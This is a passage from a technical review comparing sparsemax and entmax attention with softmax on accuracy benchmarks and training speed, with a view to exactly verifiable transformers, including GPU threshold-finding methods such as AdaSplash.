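A proof about a sparsemax transformer is useful in practice only if the transformer performs about as well as a softmax model. Most recent work on sparse attention uses α = 1.5, which is curved, so its good results do not show how well an exactly encodable model would perform. There are fewer comparisons at α = 2 (sparsemax). In the recent ones, two text encoders lost at most about one point on average on language-understanding tests, and a language model the size of GPT-2 had a perplexity 6.5% higher than its softmax counterpart. Training speed is a smaller obstacle than it was, because new GPU methods have removed most of the overhead at α = 1.5 and also work at α = 2.

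### Sparsemax in recent models

Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *ADASPLASH*, compared α = 1, 1.5 and 2 in two encoders, networks that turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification and search. RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters and reads up to 512 tokens, while ModernBERT-base has 149 million and reads up to 8,192. The researchers started from the existing softmax models and trained every version, including softmax, on another 2 billion tokens of educational web text. Giving the softmax versions extra training too makes the comparison fairer. In the sparse versions, α rose steadily from 1 to its target over the first billion tokens and then stayed there.

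The table gives results on four search tasks and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The search score, nDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | α | SciFact | NFCorpus | FiQA | TREC-COVID | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 51.7 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 60.1 | 83.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 27.6 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
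| RoBERTa | 2 | 52.2 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 65.5 | 83.0 |
| ModernBERT | 1 | 57.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 83.7 |
| ModernBERT | 1.5 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| ModernBERT | 2 | 58.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 71.1 | 83.7 |

RoBERTa scored higher with sparsemax than with softmax on three of the four search tasks, but its average gain came entirely from TREC-COVID. On the other three tasks, it averaged 33.9 with sparsemax and 34.2 with softmax. It also scored lower with sparsemax on seven of the eight GLUE tasks, with the largest drop, from 59.8 to 56.8, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. ModernBERT did better with sparsemax than with softmax on all four search tasks and equally well on GLUE.

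However, the ModernBERT result is less relevant to verification than the RoBERTa result, because Gonçalves and colleagues kept softmax in the ModernBERT layers that attend only within a local window. A solver therefore could not encode the model exactly, even with α = 2 in the other layers.

In seven of the eight search comparisons, α = 1.5 scored higher than α = 2. The researchers suggest that the stronger sparsity at α = 2 may have excluded relevant information. Their table has one score per entry and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

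The most direct evidence on text generation comes from Somani, who trained GPT-2-sized models with the same data pipeline and changed one component at a time. Somani reports loss on OpenWebText and perplexity on WikiText-103.

| Model | Loss | Change from softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, GELU, layer normalization | 3.1340 | | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax, GELU, layer normalization | 3.1973 | +0.0633 | 55.72 |
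| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU, layer normalization | 3.1969 | +0.0629 | 57.19 |
| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU, normalization removed after training | 3.2056 | +0.0716 | 52.51 |

Sparsemax alone raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.0633, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 23.0 to 24.5. Removing layer normalization added 0.0087, and switching to LeakyReLU, a piecewise-linear activation function, added nothing. Sparsemax therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total increase from the three changes that make the model easier to verify.

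The WikiText results are less consistent. Perplexity rose by 5.2% with sparsemax alone, but the model without layer normalization, which had extra training, had slightly lower perplexity than the softmax baseline. Somani measured language quality only by loss and perplexity, so these experiments do not show whether the sparsemax model is worse at tasks such as answering questions.

### What changes at α = 1.5

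Language models with 1.5-entmax show no comparable drop in accuracy. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. Its validation loss was 3.263 with 1.5-entmax and 3.283 with softmax. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 30.6% with 1.5-entmax and 30.4% with softmax.

The sparsemax model in Somani's experiment did worse than softmax, while this 1.5-entmax model did slightly better than softmax. The two experiments used different data and training recipes, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to α. Training language models at both values of α with the same recipe would give a clearer answer.

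Sparsemax may be harder to train because small changes in the score of a token with zero weight do not affect the output, so training gets no signal to raise that score. This is true of every entmax function above α = 1, but sparsemax usually gives zero weight to more tokens. Raising α gradually, as in the encoder experiments, keeps more tokens in the support early in training. Somani does not report a version that does this, so it is unclear whether it would have reduced the loss.

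On a larger scale, Gonçalves and colleagues trained language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each for their 2026 follow-up, AdaSplash-2. Every sparse model used α = 1.5. They also varied how the models represent position. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. NAPE, described earlier, uses ALiBi in half the heads and gives the other half no position information.

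| Position method | Normalization | Short tasks, 350M | Short tasks, 1B | RULER, 1B | HELMET, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | softmax | 47.3 | 52.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| RoPE | 1.5-entmax | 47.7 | 51.2 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| NAPE | softmax | 47.1 | 53.0 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| NAPE | 1.5-entmax | 48.1 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

The short tasks are nine tests of language prediction and multiple-choice reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, and the HELMET tasks used here test learning from many examples in the prompt. Both long-text columns show results on 32,000-token inputs after further training on long texts.

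The benefit of 1.5-entmax depends on the position encoding. On RULER, it scored lower than softmax with RoPE but higher with NAPE, at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The best architecture for softmax therefore isn't always the best one for sparse attention, and a fair comparison has to tune the rest of the architecture for each.

A trained softmax model can be converted to sparsemax or entmax without training from scratch. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the attention in the 1-billion-parameter softmax model with NAPE to 1.5-entmax, its average on the short tasks fell from 53.0 to 42.2. The average recovered to 52.9 after 1 billion more tokens of training and reached 53.5 after 10 billion. Models trained from the start on 60 billion tokens reached 53.7 with softmax and 54.4 with 1.5-entmax. These results cover only one architecture at α = 1.5, but the RoBERTa experiment shows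 that a similar conversion can work at α = 2, with a loss of about one point on GLUE.

Vasylenko and colleagues tested the longest inputs, using small transformers with α = 1.5 trained on synthetic sequences of 64 tokens. When the task was to sort a list of tokens at twice the training length, softmax never produced a correct answer and plain entmax was right 99.3% of the time. At four times the length, plain entmax fell to 57.8%. On a recall task, softmax did better than plain entmax until the input was 256 times longer than in training (80.2% against 66.8%). With the learned scale described earlier, entmax scored 95.3% at 1,024 times the training length, compared with 3.0% for softmax and 9.3% for plain entmax.

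They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. On PIQA, a short test about everyday physical situations, softmax scored 65.1% and entmax 63.6%. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens from ArXiv, perplexity was 12.71 with softmax, 10.07 with entmax and 10.01 with its scaled version.

Much of the benefit on retrieval comes from a learned scale that grows with input length, rather than from entmax's zero weights. In a test of finding a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of simple filler text, plain softmax scored 0.8% and plain entmax 1.2%. With the scale, softmax scored 75.2% and entmax 97.4%. However, an exactly encodable model could not use the learned scale.

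### Early tests on classification

The 2016 paper that introduced sparsemax tested it as attention on 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The model was a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, with one attention mechanism. It had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither.

| Attention | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.84% | 80.99% |
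| softmax | 82.86% | 82.08% |
| sparsemax | 82.52% | 82.20% |

Sparsemax was slightly better than softmax on the test set and slightly worse on the development set, so the two were effectively equal. This comparison is not very sensitive, though, because removing attention lowered accuracy by only about one point.

The same researchers also used sparsemax for the final output of classifiers that can give an item several labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the decisions, and macro-averaged F1 weights each label equally. On Reuters news articles, with 103 possible labels, sparsemax scored 80.00 micro and 61.27 macro, and softmax scored 79.47 and 56.30. On images of scenes, with six labels, softmax scored higher, with 74.01 micro and 75.03 macro against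 73.45 and 74.57 for sparsemax. Across five datasets, sparsemax beat softmax in six of the ten comparisons.

These multi-label results are better evidence about the choice of output function than about attention, where exact verification needs sparsemax. The lane-departure transformers of Liao and colleagues are closer to the intended use, but their task is too easy to show a small loss of accuracy. Their two-layer sparsemax models were at least 98.5% accurate, so a softmax model could have been at most 1.5 percentage points better.

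### Translation and the effect of the output layer

Sparsemax's worst results are in translation. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent models to translate between English and each of German, Japanese and Romanian. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's words and phrases with those of a human reference. The table shows four of the six directions, each averaged over three training runs.

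| Direction | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 21.86 | 22.42 | 20.82 |
| English to Japanese | 25.21 | 26.00 | 23.84 |
| Romanian to English | 29.12 | 30.15 | 29.20 |
| English to Romanian | 28.12 | 28.84 | 28.03 |

1.5-entmax scored best in all six translation directions. Sparsemax scored more than a point below softmax when translating into German and Japanese, and about the same as softmax in both Romanian directions.

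However, each model used the same α in attention and in the output layer that predicts the next word, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Changing α in the output layer changes the training objective as well as the probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, which becomes infinite if that probability is zero, as it can be with a sparse output layer. Peters and colleagues therefore used a matching loss for each α. With a sparse output layer, this loss reaches zero once the correct word's score leads the others by enough to receive all the probability, and training stops raising that score. With softmax, the loss never reaches zero.

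On German–English validation data, the sparsemax output layer gave a positive probability to an average of 7.55 words from a vocabulary of 17,993, compared with 16.13 for 1.5-entmax. A sentence usually has several good translations, so ruling out too many words could make the model worse.

A second experiment on German–English translation varied α separately for attention and the output layer. With the output layer fixed at α = 1.5, moving attention from softmax towards sparsemax raised validation accuracy very slightly. With attention fixed at α = 1.5, changing the output layer's α had a much larger effect, with accuracy peaking at an α of about 1.33 and falling at higher values. Most of the BLEU loss with sparsemax therefore probably came from the output layer.

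The most obvious design for a verifiable model combines sparsemax attention with a softmax output layer, because softmax causes no difficulty at the output. That experiment did not test this combination, but Peters and colleagues did on another task, morphological inflection, in which a model produces a form of a word, such as "drawn" from "draw" and the label "past participle". The larger dataset had about 10,000 examples for each of 86 languages, and the smaller had about 1,000 for each of 102. The figures are the percentage of words produced correctly, averaged over the languages and three runs.

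| Data | Output layer | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger | softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| larger | 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| larger | sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |
| smaller | softmax | 82.55 | 83.20 | 83.13 |
| smaller | 1.5-entmax | 84.88 | 84.93 | 84.93 |
| smaller | sparsemax | 84.95 | 85.03 | 84.96 |

On the larger dataset, sparsemax attention with a softmax output layer raised the error rate from 6.85% to 9.02%, almost a third more errors. Combining the predictions of three models narrowed the 2.17-point gap only to 1.6 points. On the smaller dataset, the same change of attention raised accuracy by 0.58 points, and the results don't clearly explain the reversal.

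With either sparse output layer, the choice of attention changed accuracy by at most about 0.4 points, which agrees with the separate translation experiment. This also suggests that when sparsemax attention lowers accuracy, changing the output layer and its training loss as well may fix the problem. On the larger dataset, a model with sparsemax in both the attention and the output layer scored 94.32%, more than a point above the model with softmax in both. Changing a classifier's output layer in this way adds nothing to the verifier's work, because entmax output functions, like softmax, never change which class scores highest.

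It is less clear whether this remedy would help a language model. Predicting the next word of text is even more open-ended than translation, where a sparsemax output layer did badly. Entmax with an α of about 1.33 might work better at the output, and a verifier that only compares scores would not need to encode it.

Transformers for translation use attention throughout, so they are a harder test of replacing softmax. Correia and colleagues used entmax in every attention head, with α either fixed at 1.5 or learned, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

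| Attention | German to English | Japanese to English | Romanian to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| 1.5-entmax | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| learned α | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

Sparse attention matched or beat softmax in every direction except English to German, where 1.5-entmax scored 0.13 lower. English to German also had the largest gain, 0.91 with a learned α, and the most training data, with 4.5 million pairs compared with 200,000 to 600,000 for the others. The table has one score per model, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

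The experiment's results are good evidence that zero weights do not harm translation. They are not good evidence that a piecewise-linear model would translate equally well, because the experiment did not include a transformer with sparsemax in every head.

### Why entmax is slower to compute

Softmax suits GPUs because they can compute an attention output in a single pass over a row of scores. FlashAttention, a widely used method for softmax, loads the keys and values in blocks from the GPU's large, slower main memory into its small, fast on-chip memory. For each token j, it adds exp(zⱼ)·vⱼ to one running total and exp(zⱼ) to another. After the last token, it divides the first total by the second, so it never stores the whole row of weights.

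Entmax must find the threshold τ before it can add up the values, because each token's weight depends on τ, and τ depends on every score in the row. The obvious method stores all the scores, then sorts them or finds τ by bisection. At 8,192 tokens, one attention head has about 67 million scores, and repeatedly reading them from slow memory takes more time than the arithmetic.

Entmax slowed training modestly in the models of 2019. The recurrent German–English models of Peters and colleagues processed about 14,500 target words per second in training with softmax, 13,000 with their exact algorithm for 1.5-entmax, and 10,500 with bisection. The transformers of Correia and colleagues trained at 90% of softmax speed with 1.5-entmax and at 75% with a learned α.

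Softmax then became much faster through methods like FlashAttention, and the gap widened. With their 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and inputs of 1,024 tokens, Gonçalves and colleagues measured the following costs:

| Method | Seconds per training step | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| softmax with FlashAttention-2 | 0.98 | 52.5 GB |
| 1.5-entmax with AdaSplash | 1.03 | 52.5 GB |
| 1.5-entmax with sorting | 3.61 | 73.8 GB |
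| 1.5-entmax with bisection | 7.78 | 77.6 GB |

The older methods for entmax were about four and eight times slower than softmax. AdaSplash, a 2025 method, was 5% slower and used no extra memory.

### Finding the threshold in fewer passes

AdaSplash saves time by making better guesses at τ. Let f(t) be the sum of the weights that a threshold t would produce, minus 1, so that f(τ) = 0. Bisection uses only the sign of f at each guess. Halley's method also uses the slope f′ and the rate at which the slope changes, f″:

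new guess = t − 2·f·f′ / (2·f′² − f·f″)

All three quantities are sums over the row, so a GPU can compute them block by block without storing the scores. If the new guess falls outside the interval known to contain τ, the method takes a bisection step instead, which guarantees that it converges.

For the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) at α = 1.5, the initial interval for the threshold has its midpoint at about −0.189. One Halley step from there gives −0.16197, and the true threshold is −0.16196. Bisection would next try −0.083, which is further from the threshold than the midpoint. On random scores, Gonçalves and colleagues' method reached machine precision in 3 steps, compared with 23 for bisection. It computed entmax for rows of 8,192 scores in 2.38 milliseconds, while the standard bisection code took 36.67 milliseconds.

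At α = 2 the formula becomes simpler. The factor in front of f″ is 2 − α, which is zero, so the Halley step reduces to a Newton step, t − f/f′. The slope f′ is minus the number of scores above t. If S is the set of those scores, the new guess is

(sum of the scores in S − 1) / |S|,

which is the formula for the sparsemax threshold with support S. Starting from the midpoint of the initial interval, 0.533, the scores above it are 1.2 and 0.9, and the step gives 0.55, the exact threshold. The iteration has to repeat only if the guess picked the wrong support.

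AdaSplash-2, by Gonçalves and colleagues, improves the starting guess for τ. It first finds the top score in the row, then shifts and scales the scores so that the top one equals 1 and τ lies between 0 and 1. A second pass counts how many scores fall into each of a few equal bins, eight by default. AdaSplash-2 then solves for τ as if every score were at the lower edge of its bin. This problem is small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory, and its solution is the starting guess.

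In the sparsemax example, the shifted scores are 1, 0.7 and −0.1, and the true threshold τ is 0.35. The third score is below 0, so its token gets no weight. The other two round down to 0.875 and 0.625, which gives a starting guess of (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The guess is provably never above τ, so it never excludes a token that should receive weight, and it is less than one bin width (here 0.125) below τ. One Newton step then gives exactly 0.35. In general, one or two steps are enough.

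### When zeros make training faster

Even with a good first guess, entmax needs several passes over the keys, so its forward pass, which computes the output, tends to be slower than softmax's. Skipping zeros can make up the lost time. AdaSplash-2 records which 64-by-64 blocks of weights contain a non-zero entry and computes only those. The backward pass, which computes the gradients for training, skips the same blocks, and the savings there matter more because it takes most of the training time.

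On one NVIDIA A6000 GPU, AdaSplash-2 was faster than FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60% of the blocks were zero, and more than twice as fast when nearly all were. Gonçalves and colleagues also timed it on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using patterns of zeros from their 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage grew with input length, but they chose a layer with many zero blocks, so a whole model would probably gain less. They compared AdaSplash-2 with FlashAttention-2 because the newer FlashAttention-3 relies on features of later GPUs. They expect that AdaSplash-2 could use most of FlashAttention-3's improvements.

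Sparsemax should benefit from skipping zeros at least as much as 1.5-entmax does. In the layers of ModernBERT where Gonçalves and colleagues replaced softmax, 99% of the attention weights were zero with sparsemax (α = 2), compared with 95% at α = 1.5. Their language-model timings are for α = 1.5, so the speed of a large sparsemax model still needs to be measured.

The older methods limited research on long inputs. On legal documents of 8,192 tokens, RoBERTa took about 36 minutes per training epoch with softmax, 38 minutes with AdaSplash and more than four hours with bisection. Bisection also needed 508 GB of memory instead of 75. The choice of method hardly matters on short inputs. At 512 tokens, ModernBERT took 0.09 seconds with ordinary sorting and 0.10 with AdaSplash. The one transformer whose sparsemax attention a solver has verified over a continuous region takes ten tokens as input,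 so training models of that size needs no special GPU code.

These methods speed up training more than inference. Generating text requires only the forward pass, where entmax makes its extra passes and gains least from zeros. To generate text with their own language models, Gonçalves and colleagues used a simpler version that stores all the scores in memory, and they found this faster at the lengths they tested. They leave a fully optimized inference method to future work.
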